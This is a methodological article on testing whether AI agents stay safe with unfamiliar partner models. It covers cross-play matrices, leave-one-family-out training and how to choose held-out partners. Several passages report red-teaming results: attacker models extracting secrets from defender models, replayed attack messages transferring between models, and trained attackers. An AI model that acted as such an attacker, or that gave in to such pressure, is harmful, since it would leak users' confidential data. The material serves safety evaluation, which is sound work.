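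Jain and colleagues compared released models and trained none of them, so their results don't show whether safety training transfers to unfamiliar partners. The developers may have used any number of partners in safety training, so we can't assume that a model's copy is its familiar partner or that the other two models were held out. The matrix also has no row for a model without safety training. The data therefore can't show that training works better with unfamiliar partners, although the table would imply this if read as a transfer test.

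In one follow-up, Jain and colleagues compared the same models before and after adding a paragraph to the prompt that told the defender to trust the main part of its input over later additions that contradict it. Over six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270. The drop was largest against Gemini, from 58 to 27 of 90 battles, compared with 28 to 24 against GPT-5.4 and 24 to 19 against Opus. Opus was the only attacker, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the improvement carries over to other partners. Repeating it with GPT-5.4 and Gemini as attackers would begin to test that.

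The main matrix has no benign-task score either. In a small pilot with the same three models, a judge model rated 22 of 30 answers to ordinary requests as helpful without the extra paragraph and 23 of 30 with it. So the added caution doesn't seem to have come from refusing ordinary requests, but the ratings are hard to check because the researchers didn't save the questions.

### How the rules change the result

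The safest and least safe defenders in the matrix are 8.9 points apart, and some changes to the rules of the battle had larger effects. The figures that follow are the attackers' success rates, so lower is safer.

Attackers won 3 of the 945 battles (0.3%) in the first round, 48 by round 5, and 108 (11.4%) by round 15. The total was still rising when the battles stopped, so a 15-round test understates how often attackers could win with more rounds. Between rounds 1 and 15, the attackers' cumulative win rate rose from 0% to 7.9% against Opus, from 0% to 9.5% against GPT-5.4, and from 1.0% to 16.8% against Gemini.

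The ranking of Opus and GPT-5.4 depends on both the round limit and the scoring rule. After ten rounds, Opus had lost 23 battles and GPT-5.4 had lost 21, but after fifteen, Opus had lost 25 and GPT-5.4 had lost 30. The main scoring rule mostly checks particular parts of the output and can miss a secret that appears inside a refusal. A broader rule, which searches everything the defender wrote, raises Opus's losses to 48 and GPT-5.4's only to 34. Some of the extra cases are defenders repeating text that the attacker had supplied, which breaks the rule without revealing anything new. Neither ranking deserves much weight, because the order changes so easily.

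Results also depend on what each side remembers. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles. Attackers that had the same 15 attempts but couldn't see this history won none. An evaluation that sends 15 unrelated messages is therefore much easier to pass than one in which the partner learns from its earlier attempts.

Jain and colleagues then varied the defender's memory and the attacker's instructions. The instructions were written either for a defender that would start afresh every round or for one that would remember the conversation. Each cell contains 54 battles, all with Opus as the attacker.

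| Attacker's instructions assume | Defender forgets | Defender remembers |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh defender each round | 57.4% | 31.5% |
| One continuing conversation | 3.7% | 14.8% |

With the first set of instructions, giving the defender a memory cut the attacker's success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. Nearly all of the drop came from one of the three scenarios, where the attacker's wins fell from 13 to 1. In the other two combined, they fell from 18 to 16. The attacker was also acting on a false assumption about the defender.

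With the second set, memory appears to have made the defender less safe, though the numbers are small (2 wins against 8), so testers shouldn't conclude that memory protects agents in general. The test should match how the real deployment uses memory. For example, an office agent that keeps one long thread with its colleague needs a test with memory, and a public service where anyone can open a new session needs one without it.

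### Live partners and replayed messages

All the pairings so far used live partners, which write each message in response to what the focal agent has just done. It takes less compute to save the partner's messages from one run and send them unchanged to other agents.

Jain and colleagues replayed the attacker's messages from 62 successful battles, sending each sequence three times to each of the three defenders. The messages worked in 125 of 186 trials (67.2%) against the defender that had originally failed, and in 44 of 372 (11.8%) against the other two. The 11.8% should be compared with 67.2% rather than 100%, because even the original defender resisted the same messages about a third of the time.

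How well attacks transfer also depends on which model they were developed against. Messages that had worked on GPT-5.4 also worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, about as often as on GPT-5.4 itself, but messages that had worked on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A tester who collected attacks on Gemini and replayed them to GPT-5.4 would have found GPT-5.4 very safe, mainly because nobody had designed those attacks for it.

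Claims about unfamiliar partners are usually about how often harm occurs when the partner adapts to the agent. Measuring this requires a live partner, because replay only shows how an agent responds to a fixed set of messages.

Replay has one advantage for comparing two agents, because it gives both exactly the same input. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses fixed material this way, putting one model after another into a single role while keeping the rest of the team the same. When a trained agent is compared with an untrained one, replay removes the partner's random variation.

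But if the messages come from successful attacks on the untrained agent, they target its weaknesses, and the training presumably fixed some of those. The trained agent will then look safer than it would with a live partner, which could search for new ones.

Studies outside security suggest that the bias occurs in some settings but not all. In *TurnFlow* (2026), where a language model plays the user, replaying conversations recorded with one model shifted another model's results towards the first model's. *AMemGym* (2026) found that recorded conversations were usually an acceptable substitute for live ones when comparing plain language models, but could mislead developers choosing settings for an agent's memory.

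Replay did better in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026). Scripted and live conversations gave similar scores, with a significant difference in 4 of 12 comparisons, and the scripted ones cost far less. That makes sense if the speakers would have said much the same thing whichever system was translating. But when a pushy colleague wants the customer's file, its next message depends on how the office agent refused the last one. The matrix needs live partners for that kind of scenario, and replay is more useful afterwards, for finding out why the trained and untrained agents differed in a particular cell.

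## Leaving one model family out of training

The cross-play matrix compares agents without training them further. When the agents are released models, as in Jain and colleagues' security battles, outsiders can't tell which partners were familiar from training. A developer training its own agent can control which partners are familiar by choosing which model families to include in training.

In a leave-one-family-out experiment, the developer gathers partners from K model families and trains the agent K times from the same starting point. Each run leaves out every model from one family and uses the other K − 1 families. The developer then tests every trained agent with partners from all K families. With five families, the developer would train five versions of the office agent, one that never practised with a Gemini model, one that never practised with a Qwen model, and so on.

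The results form a matrix in which each row is a training run and each column is a partner family. The agent is paired with the family left out of its training in the diagonal cells, and with families it trained with in all the others.

Training once and leaving out the same model family for every test takes much less compute than retraining with a different family left out each time, but the results then depend heavily on which family is left out. If its models rarely make unsafe requests, almost any agent will pass. Rotating the omitted family tests agents with each family as an unfamiliar partner.

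### Why the whole family has to go

A weaker version of the experiment leaves out a single model but keeps others from the same family in training. The agent may then learn from those models how the missing one tends to behave.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) found this kind of carry-over between related models when testing whether models can spot grammatical errors in 30 languages. Linguists wrote candidate sentences and kept only those that fooled at least two of five panel models, which came from Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. This selection made the test especially hard for the panel models, and perhaps for their relatives too. To check, Burkert and colleagues left out each family's panel model in turn, kept only the sentences that had fooled at least two of the other four, and rescored every model.

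On a scale from −1 to 1, Meta's models gained 0.113 more than models from other families, DeepSeek's gained 0.069 more and xAI's 0.068 more. The effect persisted after excluding the panel models, at 0.116 for Meta and 0.058 for DeepSeek. xAI's panel model, Grok 4.1 Fast, was not among the scored models, so xAI's effect came entirely from other models in the family, such as Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3. The effect was negligible for Google (+0.022) and OpenAI (−0.014).

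This check involved no retraining and did not test safety. But it suggests that models in the same family can share weaknesses, more so in some families than in others. A new Grok model, for example, may not be an unfamiliar partner for an agent that has trained with an earlier one. The boundaries of a family are also uncertain. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) reports larger differences in one conversational habit between variants of a single Llama model than between models from different families.

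Two studies of automatic monitors show how much test results can depend on having similar data in training. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) trained a predictor of agent failures on five collections of agent runs and tested it on a sixth. The predictor used information about which earlier steps each step relied on, and Zhao compared it with a control version that had those links scrambled. In the test where the predictor had its largest lead over the control, it fell behind once Zhao also withheld the collections with similar tasks, although this also left less data to train on.

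*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) describes detectors trained on four datasets about compliance and tested on seven about safety. They scored 0.552 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors trained and tested on the same kind of data scored between 0.78 and 0.98.

### Keeping the partner the same

Let $S(-j, f)$ be the agent's safety score with family $f$ after training without family $j$. The loss for family $f$ is

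$$L_f = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq f} S(-j, f) \; - \; S(-f, f).$$

The first term is the average score with $f$ of all the agents that practised with it. The second is the score of the one agent that didn't. In the matrix, this means taking a column, averaging its off-diagonal cells and subtracting the diagonal one. Here is an invented example with three families, in which B's models are pushy and C's are well-mannered:

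| Family left out of training | Tested with A | Tested with B | Tested with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.80** | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.90 | **0.60** | 0.95 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.74 | **0.91** |

The agents trained with B score 0.72 and 0.74 with it, for an average of 0.73. The agent trained without B scores 0.60, so the loss for B is 0.13. The losses for A and C are 0.09 and 0.03.

Comparing cells within a column keeps the partner the same, so the partner's difficulty cancels out. Comparing cells within a row takes only one trained agent, but the results are misleading because some partners are harder to be safe with than others. The agent trained without C scores 0.91 with C and an average of 0.81 with the families it trained with, which would wrongly suggest that it is safer with unfamiliar partners. The agent trained without B would appear to lose 0.325 when paired with B, two and a half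 times the actual loss.

The untrained agent's score with $f$ cancels out too, because it would be subtracted from both sides. $L_f$ is therefore the part of the safety gain that disappears when family $f$ is unfamiliar. The untrained agent still needs testing, because a loss of 0.03 is most of the gain if training added 0.04 but less than a tenth of it if training added 0.40.

The formula also keeps the number of training families equal, at K − 1 on each side. If an agent trained with all K families were instead compared with the agent that missed $f$, the first would have practised with one more family, which can help with any partner, familiar or not. *PopGen* (2026) found that larger groups of training partners raised the reward with the worst held-out partner in the cooking game Overcooked. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), a system learned to predict from records of agents' work whether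 they would succeed. Adding a second model's records to its training, with the tasks unchanged, raised its score on a model it had never seen from 0.795 to 0.835.

The agents being compared should also receive the same total amount of training. Preeti, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to refuse unsafe prompts. When they left out HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and used about 500 prompts from a similar set called AdvBench instead, the model refused only 3% of HarmBench's requests. In another experiment, they used 800 AdvBench prompts and none from HarmBench, and the model refused all 144 HarmBench requests reserved for testing. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, but a developer who compared agents trained on different amounts of data could easily mistake the effect of too little training for a problem with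 unfamiliar partners.

One difference remains between the two sides. The agent trained without $f$ practised with every other family, while each agent it is compared with practised with $f$ but missed some other family $j$. If $f$ is an unusually instructive partner, missing it will hurt the agent with everyone, and $L_f$ will include some of that general harm. To see how much, suppose that

$$S(-j, f) = m + b_f - v_j \quad (j \neq f), \qquad S(-f, f) = m + b_f - v_f - d_f,$$

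where $m$ is a baseline, $b_f$ is how easy it is to be safe with $f$, $v_j$ is the general harm from missing $j$ in training, and $d_f$ is the extra harm from meeting the very family that was missing. Substituting these into the formula gives

$$L_f = d_f + v_f - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq f} v_j.$$

The partner's difficulty $b_f$ no longer appears, but the $v$ terms remain. They cancel only when we average the loss over all K families, which leaves the average of the $d_f$. The average loss (0.083 in the example) is therefore easier to interpret than the loss for any one family.

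These losses describe the training method, not a particular product. After the experiment, a developer will probably train a final agent with all K families and ship it. The experiment estimates how much safety that agent would lose with a new family. The estimate may be slightly pessimistic because the final agent trains with one more family than the agents in the experiment did.

### What it costs, and cheaper versions

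Suppose there are five families with two models each, and the developer leaves out each family in turn, repeating each training run with three random seeds. That makes 15 training runs. Testing one agent with 10 partner models in 4 scenarios, with 50 episodes for each combination, takes 2,000 episodes, so the 15 trained agents need 30,000 and the untrained agent another 2,000. Episodes with legitimate requests would add to this total.

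Each diagonal score, such as the one for agents trained without Qwen and tested with Qwen, comes from 1,200 episodes but only three training runs. More episodes would do little to reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between runs.

Several shortcuts are possible. The table applies each to the same example and includes the untrained agent's 2,000 episodes.

| Version | Training runs | Test episodes | What it gives up |
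|---|---|---|---|
| Full experiment | 15 | 32,000 | |
| One seed | 5 | 12,000 | Any way to tell the effect of a missing family from an accident of one run |
| Test each agent only with its omitted family | 15 | 8,000 | The scores of agents that know the family |
| Omit only two of the five families | 6 | 14,000 | Any result for the other three, and the averaging over several comparison agents |
| Always omit the same family | 3 | 8,000 | The score of an agent trained with that family |

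The leave-one-out experiment in *LatentGym* (2026) rotates four game environments, including hangman, instead of partner families. Each of four models trained on three environments and was tested only on the fourth, alongside the untrained model. This can show that training helps in a new environment. The four models alone can't show how much more it would have helped in a familiar one, because none was tested in an environment it had trained on. The researchers also trained with all the environments under the same setup, but a comparison with that training would also reflect the extra environment. Testing only on the omitted environment also saves less than it seems to if training takes more compute than testing, because all the training runs are still necessary.

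Preeti and colleagues trained one model without XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound unsafe, and another without HarmBench. They also trained a model on everything, but the formula uses only the first two. The model trained without XSTest refused 89% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, while the model trained without HarmBench refused all of them, so the loss for XSTest is 11 percentage points. Both models refused every reserved HarmBench request, so the loss for HarmBench is zero. Each omission was tested with only one seed, so the 11 points could partly be chance.

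*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) concerns a system that restores safety to models after fine-tuning has damaged it. The researchers left out three of the eight subject areas, one at a time, choosing areas that covered the range of difficulty. Each resulting version did between 0.7 and 6.7 points worse on a safety measure than a version trained on all eight. The target was the same for both versions, but the full version had an extra subject area to learn from, so some of the gap may come from less variety in training.

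No published study of safety training among agents appears to have left out each partner family in turn. The closest is *Loyal Agents* (2026), which trained two small models to protect their user's confidential information from an opponent. Both were trained only against Qwen3.5-35B and then tested against Claude Haiku 4.5. For one of them, Qwen3-4B, training reduced leaks by 43.4 percentage points against Qwen3.5-35B and by 37.6 against Haiku, so 86.5% of the improvement carried over.

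This is encouraging, and the study includes the untrained models' results against both opponents. But the missing 5.9 points may have nothing to do with unfamiliarity. Perhaps Haiku extracted less from the untrained model, which would leave less to improve, or perhaps any training helps less against Haiku. Training another copy of Qwen3-4B against Haiku, and testing both copies against both opponents, would help settle this. That would be the full experiment with K = 2, the smallest version that keeps the partner the same, though it would reveal little about other families.

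### When the missing family is the agent's own

If the office agent is itself a Qwen model, one of the five training runs will omit Qwen partners. In that run, the agent will train only with models from other families before being tested with Qwen models, including copies of itself. A company that runs many copies of one agent needs this result, but it means something different from the other four because the agent already shares the omitted partners' language and patterns of behaviour.

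This loss could be larger or smaller than the others. Shared habits might make the partner's requests easier to understand and judge, but the experiments by Vaid and by Jain and colleagues weakly suggest that a model is easily swayed by a copy of itself. The developer should therefore report the loss for the agent's own family both separately and in the average.

The developer also has to decide whether a "copy" receives the same safety training or is frozen at the start. A trained copy will behave better and better as the training goes on, while a frozen one will keep making the same unsafe requests. The test should use the same frozen copy for every trained agent so that the partner stays constant.

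The most common form of training leaves out every model family except the agent's own. *Loyal Agents* compares two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose training opponent was related only to Qwen3-4B. Both kept more than 80% of their improvement when tested against a new opponent, Haiku. Practising only with a relative evidently didn't ruin the training for Qwen3-4B, but two models and one new opponent are too few to support a general rule.

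The developer would have to repeat the experiment with a focal agent from another family to separate the effect of sharing a model family from the peculiarities of Qwen as a partner. This doubles the work, so it makes sense mainly when the loss for the agent's own family stands out.

### Choosing settings without looking

Training involves many choices, such as the learning rate, the reward and when to stop. For Gemini to stay held out, all these choices for the agent trained without it must be based on that agent's results with the other four families. This is called nested selection because settings are chosen within each training run's own set of families.

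Researchers in domain generalisation, who train image classifiers on some kinds of pictures and test them on another, have measured how much this matters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine training methods on seven datasets. For each method they tried 20 combinations of settings and picked the best in three ways:

- by accuracy on reserved pictures from the training domains (a domain is one kind of picture, such as photographs or cartoons);
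- by leaving out each training domain in turn, averaging the accuracy on the missing ones, and retraining on all of them with the best settings;
- by accuracy on the test domain itself, which they call an oracle and don't consider a valid way to compare methods.

Using the oracle instead of reserved training pictures raised average accuracy by 1.8 to 3.2 percentage points, depending on the method. Standard training was more accurate than a method called IRM with the reserved pictures (67.0% versus 66.0%), but less accurate with the oracle (68.9% versus 69.2%). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings, and that researchers should label oracle results as such.

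For the office agent, peeking would raise the diagonal scores and make the losses look too small. The average loss in the invented example was only eight points, so an increase of a few points could easily hide a real loss.

Both legitimate methods can work with partner families. The simpler one is to reserve some episodes with the training families and keep the version of the agent that does best in them. This needs no extra training, but it may favour an agent that is too specialised in those families. The reserved episodes must also differ from those in the final test, because most cells in the matrix pair an agent with a family whose episodes were used to choose its settings.

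Alternatively, the developer could run a second rotation inside the first. For example, to choose settings for the agent trained without Gemini, the developer would also leave out each of the other four families in turn. With five candidate settings and one seed, this adds 4 × 5 = 20 training runs for each omitted family, or 100 in total. Half of these are duplicates, because an agent trained without both Gemini and Qwen can be tested with Qwen to choose the no-Gemini agent's settings and with Gemini to choose the no-Qwen agent's. That leaves 50 extra runs, still more than three times the original 15.

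The inner rotation isn't clearly better, either. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, standard training averaged 63.8% accuracy with the inner rotation and 67.0% with reserved pictures. Most of the difference comes from one dataset, Colored MNIST, and without it the averages are 68.7% and 69.5%. *OoD-Bench* (2021) points out that Colored MNIST has only two training domains, so leaving one out removes much of the training data. Five families would leave three for each inner run, a less extreme loss but still a narrow group to learn from.

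A compromise is to reserve one additional family for choosing settings and leave it out of both training and the final test. *ArgBench* (2026) does this with tasks instead of families, training on all tasks except the target and tuning the learning rate and stopping point on a separate validation task. The drawback is that the rotation has one fewer family.

If the developers spent months improving the reward while watching results from all five families, every family has influenced the design, however carefully they chose the final settings. No procedure can undo that influence, but the developers can disclose it so that readers can judge how independent the test was. For example, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that scores on one of its test benchmarks influenced the choice of the starting model and of the model that supplied training examples. It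 adds that no test results affected the reward, the settings, the choice of checkpoint or the stopping point.

### New partners and new tasks

So far, the scenarios have been the same in training and testing. In real use, the office agent will meet new colleagues while doing new jobs, and it may cope with either change alone but not with both. Testing all four combinations separates the two effects, which the Concordia contest couldn't do because it changed both at once. The numbers here are invented:

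| | Scenarios from training | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar partners | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Unfamiliar partners | 0.88 | 0.62 |

On their own, new partners lower the agent's score by 0.07 and new scenarios lower it by 0.09. If these losses added up, the agent would score 0.79 when both are new. It scores 0.62, so a test that used only familiar scenarios would badly underestimate the danger of unfamiliar partners. To keep partner difficulty constant here as well, the top row should average the off-diagonal cells of the rotation and the bottom row the diagonal cells, so every family counts equally in both rows.

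There is some reason to expect safety training to have trouble with new tasks in particular. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents, including a Llama 3.2 model handling customer records, to imitate either a safe teacher or one that did the same tasks while ignoring safety. The two teachers were about equally easy to copy on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to copy on new tasks.

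Slutzky and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, based on a simple control problem in which the safe controller must withstand disturbances. They prove that in many cases the best safe controller has a higher *Lipschitz constant* than the best controller without the safety requirement. This constant is the most the controller can change for a given change in the task. When it is high, a small change in the task can require a very different response, so examples from other tasks are a poor guide. The same might be true of a small change in the partner, but the study varied only the tasks.

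*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) compares training with varied partners to training on varied kitchen layouts in the game Overcooked. Agents trained on a single layout, using either of two methods designed to prepare them for different partners, earned no reward with new partners on 100 new layouts. An agent that had practised only with itself, but on a huge number of layouts, did far better there. It also outscored the agents trained by both methods when paired with new partners on the five standard layouts, even though they had trained on those layouts and it had never seen them. With human partners, however, one of the two methods scored higher than this agent on the layouts tested.

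Most of these partners were agents from other seeds, and the score was reward, so the result may not hold for safety training with language models. Still, it suggests that a developer with a limited budget should consider adding both scenarios and partner families to the training. The zero scores on new layouts also show why each of the four combinations needs a benign-task score.

Within the five-family budget, the developer could train on two of the four scenarios and keep the other two for testing. This requires no more training runs or test episodes, but each of the four combinations is then tested on only half as many episodes.

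## Choosing the held-out partners

Leaving out one model family at a time tests an agent with whichever models its developer gathered, but customers may connect it to quite different ones. To support a claim about deployment, the tester has to choose partners that resemble those the agent will interact with, and which partners are suitable depends on how the claim is worded.

### What the claim covers

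No set of partners can show that an agent is safe with "any model", because that includes models nobody has built yet. There is also no complete list of existing models to sample from. Even with such a list, an agent that was safe with eight randomly chosen partners could still be unsafe with up to 31% of the models on it (at 95% confidence). The tester can only choose partners that differ as much as possible and name the kinds tested, instead of claiming that the agent is safe with any model.

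Which models count as "leading commercial models" depends on what one measures. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agent products and found that nearly all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models, gives a very different list. Chinese companies made the five most-used models there in the week of October 5 to 11, according to Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion of the 172 trillion tokens (small units of text), while Claude Opus 5.5 came eighth.

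Both lists have gaps. Staufer and colleagues left out agents built for a single field, such as law, and OpenRouter doesn't count the traffic of companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. If the office agent is already in use, its own message logs are probably a better guide than either list.

If the claim is about "agents that may be hostile", a partner model's market share hardly matters, because the attacker chooses the model and writes its instructions. The test set needs capable partners that are trying to get the customer's file, and the agent's worst result matters more than its average.

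### Five assistants can be one kind of partner

Partners can differ in model family, capability, disposition, post-training style and harness. Varying only the family may test the office agent on the same easy situation repeatedly. For example, if the partners are the standard assistants from five companies, all five may simply accept the agent's refusal, because all five companies train their assistants to be polite and helpful.

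Some evidence suggests that assistants from different companies are alike, at least in what they write. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and found an average similarity of 71% to 82% between different models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that any two answers to the same prompt will look similar. It found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas still exceeded the original study's similarity threshold for convergence, though the original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often. Changing the model does add some variety. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), which covers 23 models and 13 languages, similarity was 0.857 between responses from the same model and 0.750 between responses from different models.

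Models that write alike may still behave differently in a team. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) comes closer to measuring behavior by having DeepSeek and GPT agents run a simulated supply chain. Their results differed significantly in 9 of 12 conditions, but the differences faded among the most capable models. Five leading assistants may therefore offer less variety than five smaller ones.

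A company's name is also a poor guide to how its models behave. In Affonso's games, GPT-4.1 resembled the Claude models, cooperating 72.2% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 1.5% after a defection. Gemini 2.0 Flash resembled GPT-5 Nano, rarely cooperating in either case. Successive models from one company can also differ greatly, so readers learn very little from a report that names "a Gemini partner" without the version. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

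Disposition is the easiest property to vary, because the tester can set it with instructions. The organisers of the Concordia contest wrote background players that were naively altruistic, stubborn or willing to cooperate only if others did, as Smith and colleagues describe. They also added uncooperative groups for the final evaluation. For the office agent, the equivalents could be a colleague that asks only for what its task requires, one that forwards other people's requests without checking them, and one that tries to get the file.

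Partners also differ in whether they adapt to the agent being tested. *NestRL* (2026) tested a GPT-6.1 agent on preparing recipes with a partner. The agent succeeded every time with partners that didn't adapt and 89% of the time with adaptive partners that could prepare every recipe. Its success rate fell to 33% when the adaptive partners had differing abilities, so that some couldn't follow its choice of recipe.

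The earlier comparisons of Llama variants and of defending harnesses showed that post-training and harness can matter as much as model family. A test set should therefore include at least one customised model and more than one harness.

### How ZSC-Eval selects partners

Researchers who train game agents have a more exact way to decide whether two partners are different. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a toolkit for testing zero-shot coordination (ZSC), which means working with a new partner without practice, in Overcooked and a football game. The toolkit generates many candidate partners, selects a varied subset and compares the agent's result with each partner to the best result possible with that partner.

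To generate candidates, it gives each partner its own reward for particular events:

$$r_w = r + \phi(s,a)^{\top} w.$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary game reward, $\phi(s,a)$ records which events happen when the players take actions $a$ in situation $s$, and $w$ gives the partner's preferences as weights on those events. In Overcooked, the events include picking up an onion and delivering a soup. A partner with a strong negative weight on delivery tends to cook and leave the serving to its teammate. At most three events get a weight, which rules out very strange behaviour, and the game reward discourages sabotage.

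Each partner trains alongside a teammate that receives only the game reward. That teammate learns approximately the *best response*, the play that earns the most with that partner. Wang and colleagues generated up to 194 candidate partners this way and discarded any that couldn't get a soup delivered even when paired with their best response.

The held-out partners were selected by comparing the best response to each candidate, rather than how the candidates themselves behaved. Two partners can behave differently and still require the same thing of a teammate. For example, a polite request for the customer's file and a blunt one both call for a refusal, so they test the same skill.

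Let $\theta_i$ be a list of how often each event occurs when the best response plays with partner $i$. Wang and colleagues look for the subset $S$ of partners that maximises

$$\det K_S, \qquad K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j.$$

The determinant is large when the lists point in very different directions and zero when one list is a weighted sum of the others. For two lists scaled to length 1, it equals $1 - c^2$, where $c$ is their similarity, so a similarity of 0.95 gives 0.10 and a similarity of 0.20 gives 0.96. The toolkit keeps up to 30 partners, including earlier, less skilled versions of those it selects. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) still uses this selection rule, choosing 12 partners from 24 or 60 candidates.

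The score, called best-response proximity, is the agent's return with a partner divided by the best response's return with the same partner. Suppose an agent earns 100 of a possible 200 points with a skilled partner and 36 of a possible 40 with a clumsy one. It scores 0.5 with the skilled partner and 0.9 with the clumsy one, although it earned more points with the skilled one.

Wang and colleagues compared ZSC-Eval's rankings with rankings from human games, using valid data from 145 participants. They ranked five training methods on two kitchen layouts, and the rank correlations were 0.90 and 1.00, where 1 means identical order. When the test partners were agents trained in self-play, the correlations with the human rankings were only 0.70 and 0.10. With five methods, a correlation of 0.90 means that two adjacent methods swapped places, so the agreement is good but rests on very few comparisons.

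With language models, training 194 partners and a best response to each would be far too expensive for most testers. Testers can instead write instructions for a few dozen partners and have someone write down how a safe agent should handle each one, such as by refusing, checking with the manager or sharing part of the file. Partners that call for the same handling count as one kind, and the tester can keep one or two of each kind.

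The scoring needs more changes. Dividing an agent's safety score by the best achievable score with the same partner changes little, because an agent can nearly always avoid causing harm itself by refusing, which puts the best score close to 1. Dividing is more useful for the benign-task score, because a confused partner may make the task impossible. The best score any tested agent achieved with that partner can stand in for the best achievable score.

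Two features of ZSC-Eval don't suit safety tests. It includes no partners designed to do harm, and its overall score averages only the middle half of the results, which leaves out the partners with which the agent did worst.

Partners written from one template also tend to resemble each other. If a developer writes 40 personalities with the same prompt, trains with 30 and tests with the other 10, those 10 are only slightly unfamiliar. Results with game agents support this concern. Kang and colleagues report that most earlier methods lost a substantial part of their Overcooked score with partners trained by a different method. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), agents from two standard methods also performed worse when the procedure for generating partners changed. The tester should therefore hold out methods of making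 partners as well as individual partners.

### Weak partners make agents look safe

Capability matters especially when the partner is hostile. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to persuade other models to comply with harmful requests, using more than 600 attacker-target pairs. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A few early Llama models resisted far better than expected from their capability, perhaps because of heavier safety training.

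So an agent can get a high safety score because the held-out partner was too weak to threaten it. If the developer later rebuilds the office agent on a stronger model and keeps the same partners, the score will probably rise even if the safety training hasn't improved. The developer also needs to run the untrained agent on the new model, to avoid crediting the training with gains that came from the stronger model.

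A simple remedy is to report scores against the partner's capability, measured for both agents on the same benchmark. The numbers here are invented:

| Hostile partner's capability | Untrained agent's safety score | Trained agent's safety score | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the agent's | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| About equal | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Well above | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

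A test with only the weakest partner would wrongly suggest that the agent is very safe and that training hardly mattered.

The table should cover only hostile partners, because capability may have the opposite effect in friendly ones. A weak but friendly model is more likely than a capable one to garble a request or send a file to the wrong address. Scores in cooperative games show no single pattern. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports that Hanabi teams combining Grok 3 Mini with the weaker o4-mini scored somewhere between the two models' self-play scores. But Wang and colleagues found that their Overcooked agents fell further short of the best possible result with expert partners than with moderate ones.

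### Scripts, released models and trained attackers

A scripted partner follows fixed rules, so a tester can rerun exactly the same partner next year. *PopGen* uses four scripted partners per game, each with a one-line rule. One of its Overcooked partners only fetches dishes and delivers soup. Partners with simple rules can still be hard to work with. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) found that agents did moderately better with new partners produced by training than with scripted ones. But a script covers only the situations its writer thought of. A partner scripted to always claim a manager's approval will repeat the claim even after the office agent has phoned the manager.

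Released models are much closer to what the agent will meet, though they change quickly. Two weeks after Chu's figures, a newer version, V4.1-Flash-1017, had overtaken V4.1 Flash at the top of OpenRouter's ranking, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid part of this problem because the tester can save a copy. They are also popular. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that all of OpenRouter's top five were open-weight in July. However, users can customise these models, so the partner a customer connects may not behave like the released version.

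The most demanding partner is one trained to make the agent fail. It has to be trained against the current agent, because attackers trained on one target often do poorly against newer ones, as Panfilov and colleagues note. For a fair comparison, the untrained agent needs its own attacker with the same training budget. If an attacker succeeds, the agent has a real weakness, but the attacker's success rate doesn't predict how often customers will see the harm. If it fails, a better attacker might still succeed.

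I would rely most on scripts to compare versions of an agent, on released models to estimate everyday risk, and on trained attackers to find weaknesses before someone else does.

### Average and worst scores

Suppose the office agent scores 0.97 with each of seven partners and 0.60 with the eighth. The plain average is 0.92. If the eighth partner sends only 2% of the agent's requests, the average weighted by use is 0.96, which is the better estimate of everyday safety. But an attacker who discovers the weakness can use the eighth partner every time, so the relevant score for that attacker is 0.60.

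The worst score can fall but never rise as the tester adds partners, so it isn't comparable between a test with five partners and one with 20. It also tends to be lower than the agent's true score with that partner, because the lowest of several results is often low partly by chance. If an agent's true score were 0.90 with each of eight partners, and it played 100 episodes with each, the lowest of the eight results would typically be about 0.86. The tester should run the worst partner again with fresh episodes and report that second result alongside the weighted average.

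### A selection for the office agent

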